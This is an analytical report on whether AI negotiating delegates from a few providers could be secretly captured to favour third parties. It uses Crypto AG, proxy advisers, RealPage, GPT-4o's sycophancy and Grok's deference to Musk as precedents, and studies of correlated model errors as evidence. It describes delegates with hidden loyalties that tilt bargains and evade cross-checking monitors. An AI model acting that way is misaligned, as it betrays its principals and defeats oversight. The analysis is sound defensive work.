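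Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the evaluators, that each firm does best to use whatever the other firm does, even though they would hire better people if neither used it. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first in either must still be better on average than the one ranked second. Second, a firm must do better when it hires after a less accurate competitor, who leaves more good candidates behind.

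In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when each firm chooses the source of advice that serves it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve, for any number of firms and sources. They assume that, for any two candidates, advice is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. This guarantee weakens gradually as advice departs from the assumption, and if the departure can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit on the loss.

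A captured delegate that chose suppliers for its principal could deliberately violate the assumption by ranking the beneficiary above better companies. If it did so rarely or only in close cases, the loss might still be modest. But the reassuring result does not extend to a captured provider's clients, because the model also assumes that firms know how good a source's advice is when they choose it, and these clients are mistaken about that.

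In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They write mainly about hiring and mention computer security only in a footnote, so each of their arguments needs checking before anyone applies it to capture.

They point out that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A shared mistake changes who those ten are. This argument does not apply to capture, because nothing fixes the number of people who lose from it. If a captured provider gains another hundred clients, another hundred people can each lose 3 units to the beneficiary.

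The same people might also lose repeatedly. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues propose in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that when decision-makers share data or models, some people may get the same bad outcome from all of them. A tenant who used one captured assistant to negotiate rent, insurance and pay could lose in all three, if the beneficiary had an interest in each.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage. If every firm hires with the same algorithm, a firm can gain by looking for good candidates the others have missed. Similarly, a rival provider could offer to get its clients 50 units instead of 47. But employers eventually learn how good their hires are, and few principals would learn how good their provider is. Competition may therefore mainly protect companies that make enough purchases to compare two providers.

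They also suggest combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they shared an average of all their separate estimates. Using the estimates separately was almost as good, and relying on one ordinary algorithm was worst. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. But if one company did the averaging, an attacker could still capture that company, so the principal, or someone the principal trusts, would have to combine the results.

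The argument that carries over best is that a single algorithm may be easier to check. An auditor with a limited budget could examine one model thoroughly instead of ten superficially, and correcting it would help everyone who used it. But a monoculture removes a useful comparison. If every delegate comes from the same captured provider and secures 47 units, nobody sees another delegate secure 50. An auditor could still compare the delegates' results across counterparties, but this would work badly if the beneficiary had no close competitors.

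Hedden and Raghavan's favourite objection to monoculture also concerns lost comparisons. When everyone shares information and picks whatever looks best so far, they may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. In simulations with two options of unknown quality, several groups that learned separately found the better option more often than one group that pooled its experience. A market with several providers would likewise produce more evidence for spotting a bad one.

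They also doubt that rival algorithms are as independent as the critics assume, because developers train them on overlapping data. This overlap matters for capture when an attacker could alter the shared data. Poisoned data that several providers used would be a common cause of capture and would raise r. A shared tendency to misread a contract would raise r only if someone had found a way to exploit it.

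### Fifty buyers with the same favourite

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which fifty AI agents hired lorries from twenty carriers over thirty days. Each agent had a load to send every day and a priority, such as low cost or reliability. It ranked its top three carriers from a list of their prices, ratings and capacities, and the load went to the first with enough room. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity and lowered them when demand fell below it.

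In the standard version, all fifty agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and could see all twenty carriers. On the first day, between 14 and 37 of them chose the same carrier, depending on the run. Across the related experiments, the highest figure was 38, or 76%. Nobody had tampered with the model. In the set of carriers the researchers describe most fully, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, so it was a reasonable choice for any individual agent.

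The favourite carrier soon ran out of capacity. In one run its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, while its price reached the maximum by day 13. Other carriers, including new ones with no ratings, took the extra loads. But this correction was expensive for the shippers. Their average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and their surplus halved.

Given the same carriers, agents using GPT, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash all chose the same one most often on the first day. The models differed over the full month, though, with choices staying fairly dispersed when all the agents used Claude. When the researchers divided the shippers among the three companies' models, the three most popular carriers ended up with 41% of recent first choices, compared with 46% when all used GPT. With only five runs of the mixed market, they could not distinguish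 this difference from chance. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the top three carriers' share to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' surplus.

The weak effect of mixing models is little evidence of whether mixing would help against capture. The three models had similar preferences without any interference, but a bribe at one company would not automatically change the other companies' models. The simulation does suggest that capture could be hard to notice. If most honest agents already prefer one carrier, a rush of orders to the carrier that benefits from the capture would not look suspicious.

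Limited capacity would also restrain favouritism that sends a firm extra business more than favouritism that gets it better terms. A carrier with ten lorries cannot accept every load that captured delegates send it, but a landlord can gain a small amount on each of 600 leases without needing more flats.

The researchers regard the agreement on the first day as an upper limit, because all fifty agents had the same basic instructions and software. Companies that designed their own agents would probably choose more varied carriers. The agents also selected carriers from a list without haggling, and the carriers did not try to influence them. In practice, a carrier that knew which model its customers used would have good reason to learn that model's preferences.

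### Can a large provider buy enough security?

The calculations above give large and small providers the same chance of capture. That may overstate the risk for large providers, which can hire more security staff and learn from attacks on more clients. The 2020 paper by Geer and colleagues gives the example of antivirus companies, which can identify new threats sooner when they have more users.

The same paper works out when this advantage would disappear. Suppose a small firm stops 75% of attacks and a large provider stops 99.9%. If each faces one attack, the small firm is safer with the large provider. But if the large provider faces 287 attacks, its chance of stopping all of them is only about 75%. With more attacks than that, the small firm would be safer on its own, as long as it still faced only one.

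In the running example, a provider with 60% of the market is worth twelve times as much to an attacker as one with 5%. If it attracted twelve times as many attacks, it would still have a 98.8% chance of stopping them all. On these figures, the large provider is much safer unless attackers concentrate almost entirely on it, as they did in the malware model. The figures are hypothetical, though, and assume that attacks are independent and have a fixed chance of success, whereas real attackers and defenders learn from failed attempts.

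A larger company can be slower to fix its weaknesses, even with a larger budget. Geer and his co-authors cite data on how quickly 300 companies repaired known software flaws. Companies with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 157 days longer than those with up to 500 to repair three-quarters of the flaws that nobody had yet exploited.

*Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) models financial transactions handled by either one large platform or two smaller ones. A client offers the platforms fees, the platforms choose how much to spend on security, and a hacker then chooses how much effort to put into an attack. The single platform always spends more on security than the two competitors combined. In large markets, it also suffers successful attacks less often. In smaller markets, two platforms with similar basic security can be at least as safe as one.

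Clients are better off with two platforms, even when the single one is safer, because they pay lower fees and a successful attack on one platform takes only part of their assets. Part of the benefit of splitting assets follows from the model's assumption that a client's harm rises with the square of the amount stolen, so one large theft hurts more than two smaller ones with the same total. A company with thousands of negotiations could spread them across providers in the same way, but someone buying a single bicycle could not. Brolley and colleagues suggest setting minimum security standards for competing platforms, which could keep much of a single platform's security without its higher fees.

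For delegates, the comparison also depends on how independent the smaller providers are. If better security reduced the largest provider's chance of capture from 5% to 1%, the chance that capture would reach most bargains in the three-provider market would fall to about 1%. This is still thousands of times higher than for ten fully independent providers with a 5% chance each, but about the same as for ten providers with a correlation of 0.2 in the simple common-cause model. The better-protected market would also have fewer captured bargains on average, 26 in 1,000 instead of 50.

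All these comparisons concern attacks from outside, but a provider's leaders may control the staff who are supposed to protect its models. Suppose that 2 percentage points of the original 5% risk came from the leaders. No amount of spending on defences against outsiders and junior employees could then bring the risk of capture below 2%.

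## Has one supplier ever swayed many clients at once?

At least one supplier's owners secretly used it against its clients for almost fifty years. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, belonged to the American CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, while it sold equipment to governments around the world. This case is the closest precedent for a captured provider. The other cases below lack a secret owner, but each shares some feature with a captured delegate.

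| Supplier | Reach | Who controlled it | How long it went unnoticed | Did another supplier's clients escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | More than 120 countries, though not all got weak machines | CIA and BND, later the CIA alone | Suspicions from the 1990s, proof after 50 years | Some did, but another Swiss maker also sold insecure devices |
| ISS and Glass Lewis | Over 90% of the market for advice on shareholder votes | Known investors | Their influence was public, but a leak at ISS lasted about five years | Yes, from the leak |
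| RealPage | About 80% of the market for rent-setting software, according to the US government | A private equity firm | Sold openly, but drew little public scrutiny until 2022 | Tenants, who bore the harm, did not choose the supplier |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Potentially most of its 500 million weekly users | OpenAI | Days | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Users who asked for its opinion on certain political subjects | xAI | Days | Yes |

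### Crypto AG

American intelligence influenced Crypto AG before it owned any of the company. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the founder, Boris Hagelin, signed an agreement with the CIA in 1960 that restricted which countries could buy his most secure machines. He received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, later agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different advice on using the machines safely.

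In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million. They held it through bearer shares and a chain of intermediaries. Even the Liechtenstein law firm that fronted for the owner did not know the BND was behind the purchase. Siemens, the German engineering company, advised Crypto AG on technical matters and was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked. The BND left in 1993 or 1994, depending on the account, and the CIA continued alone until Crypto AG was dissolved in 2018.

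An electronic cipher machine scrambles a message by combining it with a long stream of bits that should be impossible to predict. The NSA designed circuits whose output looked random but had a structure that NSA codebreakers could exploit. Some of these designs reached Crypto AG's new products through a CIA cover company and the American electronics firm Motorola. Crypto AG's chief executive knew who the owners were, but most employees did not. This caused the agencies trouble because the engineers kept improving the machines for any customer who asked.

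The weak machines did not necessarily look inferior. In the mid-1960s the NSA altered an older mechanical model, the CX-52, replacing an obvious flaw with a less obvious one. Crypto AG advertised the altered machine as more secure, and customers ordered it in quantity.

*How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (Nehring, 2020) reports that more than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment. The customers included Iran, Saudi Arabia and several NATO members, but never the Soviet Union or China. The machines accounted for roughly 40% of all the foreign communications that US codebreakers processed in the 1980s, according to Daily Sabah (2020), which cites press reports on the CIA's internal history of the operation. That is a share of intercepted messages, so it doesn't show what proportion of customers received weak machines.

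Some Crypto AG customers certainly received sound devices. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services (GPDel), distinguishes "strong" devices from "weak" ones that someone could break with a realistic effort. It finds that Crypto AG never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the equipment and even influence its design. A captured AI provider could likewise give honest delegates to the clients most able to test them. A good result for one large client would then be poor evidence that the provider treats everyone well.

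### Fifty years without proof

The operation came close to exposure in 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, on suspicion of spying. He was innocent, but Iran held him for nine months. After his return the company dismissed him, and the press took up his story. Between March and November 1994 the Swiss federal police questioned him again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of them could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The search for the owners ended at a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German capital. In their final report, in May 1995, the police admitted they had not found out who owned the company.

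GPDel found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had already learned of the American and German ownership in autumn 1993. The service told the police that it had no evidence of foreign services behind Crypto AG. At the time, it was collecting technical details of the weak machines so that it could read their messages itself, and it later did this with American consent. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of the inquiry's summary with commentary, adds that five other European countries had exchanged the weakened algorithms since 1976. A weakness introduced for one beneficiary therefore became useful to several others, and at least one of them helped to keep it secret.

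In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* obtained the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola, which listed the CIA's cover company alongside Crypto AG staff. Crypto AG stayed in business for more than twenty years after the *Sun*'s article. Proof came in February 2020, when the company no longer existed and the *Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on a leaked internal CIA history. Neither the customers' own tests nor the police investigation had produced that proof.

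Crypto AG resembles a captured provider in nearly every relevant respect. Its owners secretly used an ordinary commercial product against selected clients, who paid for it and had little reason to complain about how it worked. But a cipher machine could reveal a government's instructions to its diplomats, including the worst terms they might accept, without being able to make a concession for them. The case therefore shows how reservation prices can leak on a large scale, but not how a delegate could tilt the bargaining itself. Changing the product was also slow because customers had to buy new machines, whereas an AI provider can replace the model behind its delegates overnight.

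### Would another cipher supplier have been safer?

For a time, customers could avoid the problem by buying from Gretag, another Swiss firm. According to Crypto Museum's *Gretag*, the NSA could read no more than 7% of the traffic from the cipher machines Gretag produced in the late 1970s. Governments that bought from Gretag were probably much safer than Crypto AG's customers. The BND tried to buy Gretag and failed, then ran smear campaigns to steer customers towards Crypto AG.

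This protection did not last. In 1987 Gretag handed its business with foreign governments to a new company, Omnisec, and in 1991 the American telephone company AT&T bought the rest of its cipher business. Crypto Museum says in its account of the company that the CIA got AT&T to make the purchase, but in its timeline it calls CIA involvement a reasonable assumption. The evidence about Omnisec is better, though its quality varies from claim to claim.

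The parliamentary inquiry supports the most basic claim, that a second Swiss manufacturer sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large companies. The authorities learned of this between 2002 and 2008 and fixed the problem. GPDel does not name the manufacturer or say publicly who was responsible for the weakness. It does mention a 2007 government fact sheet. According to the fact sheet, many makers of encryption devices deliberately built in weaknesses for certain customers, and the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice.

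SRF named the company as Omnisec in November 2020, and Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices* summarises SRF's findings. The weak devices were from Omnisec's OC-500 series, and the buyers included several federal agencies and UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. UBS said it had no indication that sensitive data had been exposed. Ueli Maurer, a professor of cryptography who advised Omnisec for years, told SRF that the NSA had contacted the company through him in 1989. According to Crypto Museum's *Omnisec*, Maurer says he turned the agency down, and Omnisec claimed that no intelligence service had ever influenced it.

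The claim that the CIA secretly owned Omnisec is weaker. Crypto Museum makes it in its history of Gretag, but on its Omnisec page it mentions only American "control" and names a Swiss businessman, Urs Ingold, as the first owner. It also reports on that page that the CIA bought two other European cipher companies after the BND left Crypto AG. Overall, it is well established that another supplier sold insecure devices, and that supplier was probably Omnisec. American responsibility is plausible, but formal CIA ownership is unproven.

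Switching supplier could even have made a customer worse off. The Swiss government received secure equipment from Crypto AG, which the CIA owned, and insecure equipment from the other manufacturer, Omnisec. Gretag's foreign government customers had chosen an independent firm, but Omnisec took over its business in 1987. Switching to a rival protects a client only while the rival stays honest, and a well-funded attacker has good reason to target the firm that wary customers turn to.

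The inquiry recommended that Switzerland keep enough in-house expertise to check what it bought, and that it buy from suppliers that were demonstrably Swiss-owned and made their equipment in the country. Crypto AG and Omnisec both worked in Switzerland, so a local factory was not enough. The Swiss authorities benefited more from checking their equipment than from choosing between brands, because the checks uncovered weaknesses in several types of device, which were then repaired.

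### The two firms behind shareholder votes

A large investment fund may have to vote at thousands of company meetings a year, on matters such as electing directors and approving executives' pay. Many funds buy recommendations from a proxy adviser, and some have their votes follow the adviser's policy automatically unless they intervene. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of this market, according to an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse owns most of ISS, and the Canadian private equity firm Peloton Capital and its chairman, Stephen Smith, own Glass Lewis.

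The influence of proxy advisers is hard to measure because an adviser and its clients may oppose the same bad proposal for the same reasons. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, addressed this problem by comparing companies near a cutoff that the adviser ISS used in 2010 and 2011. ISS looked more closely at executive pay in companies whose shareholder returns fell below the cutoff. Companies just above and just below it were otherwise much alike, so the extra scrutiny gave some of them a negative recommendation almost by chance. A negative recommendation reduced support for the pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

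*The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) gives a lower figure for director elections, estimating that an ISS recommendation moved 6% to 10% of votes after allowing for other influences. Shareholders may well rely on advice more for complicated pay plans than for directors. Even the lower figure could decide a close vote. A shift of 25 points would have passed the builder's contract in the earlier housing association example, where honest support was 40%.

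The advisers publish their voting policies and a fund can reject a recommendation, so this influence is not evidence of capture. But ISS does have a conflict of interest, because another part of its business sells governance advice to the companies whose proposals it assesses. ISS keeps the two businesses separate and tells its clients about the arrangement, so they can take it into account.

ISS has also had a small case of bribery. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that an ISS employee had told a proxy solicitor, a firm that companies hire to win shareholder votes, how more than 100 ISS clients were voting. In return, the solicitor provided meals, tickets to concerts and sporting events, and an airline ticket. The leak lasted from about 2007 to early 2012, and ISS paid a $300,000 penalty. The employee did not change any recommendations, but small gifts to one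 person were enough to reveal many clients' confidential positions. Investors who used only Glass Lewis were not exposed to this leak.

The advisers came under political pressure in 2025, mostly over climate and diversity. Texas passed a law requiring them to warn clients when their advice was based on factors other than financial returns, but in August a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis. In December, Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and the Federal Trade Commission to look into possible breaches of competition law.

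The market is also changing. In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that from 2027 it would stop issuing a single set of house recommendations and offer clients a choice of viewpoints. Its clients would then vote less alike, but they would still depend on one company's research. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using proxy advisers for American votes and rely on its own AI system. If many other funds did the same with systems built on the same few models, they would depend on a few AI developers instead of two advisers.

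### RealPage and the other side of the bargain

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it under competition law. They alleged that RealPage had about 80% of the market for this kind of software, and that competing landlords gave it confidential data on their rents, lease terms and empty flats. The software used the pooled data to recommend a price for each flat. According to the complaint, the software also made recommendations easier to accept than to refuse, and landlords could have it accept some automatically.

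RealPage had sold its software openly for well over a decade, but tenants did not know how their landlord had set the rent, or that competing landlords' private data had played a part. An investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica made the practice widely known in October 2022. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants an average of $70 a month in the buildings that used them. A single tenant could hardly have detected the extra cost from a lease, since rents vary for many reasons.

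RealPage denied wrongdoing and settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying a fine or admitting liability. It agreed to stop its software from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, though it may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old. The settlement also required RealPage to change features that had limited price cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. In separate tenant lawsuits, more than two dozen landlords and managers agreed to pay over $141 million in total.

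RealPage served its clients, the landlords. If the allegations were right, the landlords gained and their tenants lost. Nobody on the tenants' side secretly benefited, so RealPage was not captured in the sense used here. But its position was similar to a captured provider's, because one company had private information from many parties and could influence thousands of bargains by small amounts.

The case also shows that choosing one's own provider carefully gives only limited protection. A tenant with a perfectly loyal delegate would still face landlords whose prices came from the same system. Even a landlord that did not use the software might charge more once its competitors had raised their rents. The tenant's delegate could bargain well and still get a worse deal than it would have in a competitive market.

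### Two assistants that changed for everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

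In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The results of automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

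The episode shows how quickly one company can change an assistant's behaviour for a very large number of people, and how a fault can pass the company's own checks, although nobody had captured the model and no third party stood to gain from the flattery. People who used Claude or Gemini did not receive the update. ChatGPT's users noticed the new tone because it was obvious in a single conversation. It would have been much harder for them to notice that a delegate had started paying $453 for a bicycle instead of $450.

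xAI's assistant Grok provides two examples that involve particular interests. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change, began publishing Grok's instructions and promised to stop employees from altering them without review. This is close to the case of an employee who captures a provider alone, but the result was so clumsy that users noticed within hours.

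In July, users could see the new Grok 4 looking up Musk's views because it displayed its searches. xAI explained that when someone asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align its answer with the company's position. xAI changed the instructions within a week of the model's release.

Of the four AI and software cases since 2024, Grok 4 comes nearest to a delegate that favours its provider's owner. It deferred to Musk, and xAI had not told users that it would. But it did so when answering questions, with no money or contract at stake, and xAI says nobody intended it. If Grok had not shown its searches, users would have had to infer the deference from its answers, which would have been difficult whenever Musk's view was common.

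### Has anyone captured AI delegates?

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known case of someone capturing a provider's AI delegates and using them against their principals in negotiations. The evidence in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* consists of laboratory demonstrations and a deployed model that consulted one individual's views, none of which involved a delegate giving away part of its principal's surplus.

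The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that providers are secure. One likely reason for it is that AI systems still do little negotiating with the power to agree terms, so an attacker would have had little to gain so far. Victims may also prefer to keep quiet. The governments whose messages the CIA and BND had read said very little after the revelations about Crypto AG, and Swissinfo suggests that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. A company that discovered its delegate had been giving away money for years might also stay silent, especially if its shareholders did not yet know.

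## How much protection does mixing providers give?

Mixing providers can mean that different principals use different providers, for example when one buyer's delegate runs on OpenAI's model and another's runs on Google's. It can also mean that one principal uses a panel, a group of delegates from different providers that jointly handle or check a single negotiation.

Spreading principals across equally secure providers makes the total loss less variable without reducing its average, as the variance formula showed. A buyer who switches from a provider with 60% of the market to one with 15% still faces the same 5% risk. Few buyers would accept a weaker delegate for a benefit that mainly helps other people.

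A company benefits directly from spreading its own negotiations across providers. If it picks a provider at random for each purchase, it can also compare the terms that different providers get in similar deals, and it pays for only one delegate per purchase. A panel of delegates from different providers costs more, but it could protect each bargain.

### Why models could check each other

Someone has to put a secret loyalty into a model, whereas accidental faults may appear in several companies' models when the companies use similar training methods. An attacker who bribes an engineer at OpenAI gains no access to Claude or Gemini, so if ChatGPT's delegates secretly favour a particular insurer, Claude's and Gemini's probably don't. A principal who shows all three the same quotes may find that only ChatGPT's delegate recommends that insurer.

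Such a disagreement would give the principal a reason to look again at a deal that seemed normal, though it wouldn't prove capture, because honest models disagree too. Spreading principals across providers helps for a similar reason. If an insurer does unusually well only against ChatGPT's users, someone who sees many policies could notice.

The argument for mixing providers fails if one attacker reaches every company. A state might place agents in all of them, and American intelligence may have influenced both Crypto AG and its Swiss rival Omnisec. The argument also fails if one company's models become far more capable than the rest, because no other model could then judge its delegate's work. A weaker model might accept a clever excuse for a concession, or raise so many mistaken objections that the principal stops listening.

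Cross-checking also requires the honest models to detect what the captured one has done. If they all miss the same things, approval by models from three companies gives less protection than it seems to. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, mostly on questions with known answers.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third by chance. On a harder set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% by chance.

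Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A principal who picks the three most accurate delegates may therefore get three that are unusually alike. Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, so a panel with one of them would have gained almost nothing by adding the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

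The same researchers also simulated 20 firms screening job applicants, each inviting its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would have received no invitation. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Different principals can therefore reach similar decisions even when they use different models.

A correlation between errors can be converted into an effective number of independent votes. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

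effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, three models count as three votes. If ρ is 1, they count as one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Among the six leading models in the study, those from different companies shared about as many errors as three versions of Google's Gemini did.

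Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On one set of sentences, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On another, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best model 84.2%.

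Results were similar for legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Models of similar capability answered more alike than models from the same company. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

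At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is encouraging for cross-checking, because a single honest objection may be enough to make a principal look again. But at least one model was wrong on 69% of the questions. A principal who investigated every disagreement would have to investigate most questions, and would still need a way to tell which model was right.

### Choosing a more varied panel

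A principal can try to pick models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, proposed a way to do this using only the models' outputs. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, as a computer compresses files. Two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They treated pairs that compressed poorly together as more diverse, after adjusting for length and the characters used.

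Tieman and Markou then tested panels of five on ten sets of questions. With majority voting, the most diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar ability. They also gave more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. The method removed about one wrong answer in ten, using only information that a customer could collect. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because current models are not very diverse.

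Another option is to add weaker models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made many more errors, and majority accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

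This result matters if one company's models become far more capable than the others. Less capable models could still check simple matters fairly independently, such as whether a contract contains a fee the principal never agreed to. They would be less useful against a delegate that could choose concessions too subtle for them to recognise.

Model family is a poor guide to whether two models will make different mistakes. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several models the same evidence on 300 factual claims. They measured shared errors on a scale where 0 means errors coincide as often as expected from the models' accuracy and 1 means they always coincide. A large Qwen model, from Alibaba, scored 0.78 when paired with a Gemma model of similar size, from Google, but only 0.52 when paired with a smaller Qwen model.

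Contrary to the researchers' expectations, an auditor from another model family did not catch more of the large Qwen model's errors than one from the same family. The most useful combination was two Qwen models, one that often declined to give a verdict and one that decided more readily. This pairing could help with ordinary mistakes, but it would offer little protection if someone had captured the company behind both models.

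### How much agreement is too much?

These studies depend on a judgement about how often independent models should agree. Independent models may both get a question wrong because it is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and test it on the data that Kim and colleagues used. When they allowed for differences in question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

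Their correction may remove too much, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the correction treats a question that exposes it as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which showed almost no excess agreement until the researchers added models from other companies. Shared errors are therefore hardest to measure when nearly all models share them.

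Two of the other studies avoid this problem by measuring difficulty separately. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators. Nine independent models with the same abilities should have reached about 94% accuracy on the first set of sentences, but the actual panel reached 72%. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues used small models' mistakes to estimate how hard each question was for the leading models. After accounting for difficulty, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The questions that are hard for people and small models may differ from those that are hard for leading models, but these results suggest that much of the similarity between models is not due to question difficulty.

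The choice of baseline also affects the highest correlation reported. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. However, part of any such correlation comes from the events. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The models are also several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current delegates.

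### The same question, different sources

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ran a test closer to what a shopping delegate would do. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it put 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini with web search switched on and recorded which websites each assistant consulted. It asked 350 shopping questions about electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport, and 200 follow-up questions about offers and prices at French retailers.

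The assistants used noticeably different sources. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87% of the first questions, while Reddit was not among Gemini's ten most consulted sites. Gemini most often consulted YouTube and the retailer Cdiscount, at about 19% each. In the follow-up questions, Gemini consulted the price comparison site Idealo 174 times and ChatGPT 32 times. ChatGPT also often translated French questions into English before searching, which led it to more English-language sites.

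This kind of diversity could help against attempts to influence delegates through the web. A seller who planted misleading reviews on Reddit would have a better chance of reaching ChatGPT's users than Gemini's. Most of the studies of shared errors gave models questions or evidence without letting them search, so they may underestimate how much delegates that do their own research differ.

The authority says its results are not statistically significant. It ran the test through the companies' APIs, and the ordinary apps may behave differently. The published results cover the assistants' sources but not the products they recommended. Two assistants could read different reviews and still choose the same laptop, much as the freight agents in the earlier simulation chose the same carrier whichever company's model they used.

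### From shared mistakes to shared capture

ChatGPT and Claude may misunderstand the same clause because they learned from similar texts, but those texts don't let an engineer at OpenAI change Claude. The correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found therefore cannot be used as r, the correlation between captures in the variance formula. r could be much lower, and nobody has measured it.

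Shared mistakes still weaken a panel, because honest members may miss the same tilt. If two honest checkers each miss half of all tilts, both will miss a given tilt 25% of the time when their errors are independent, and 39% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.56. A captured delegate that knew the other members' common weaknesses could escape detection even more often by making concessions where they are likely to miss them.

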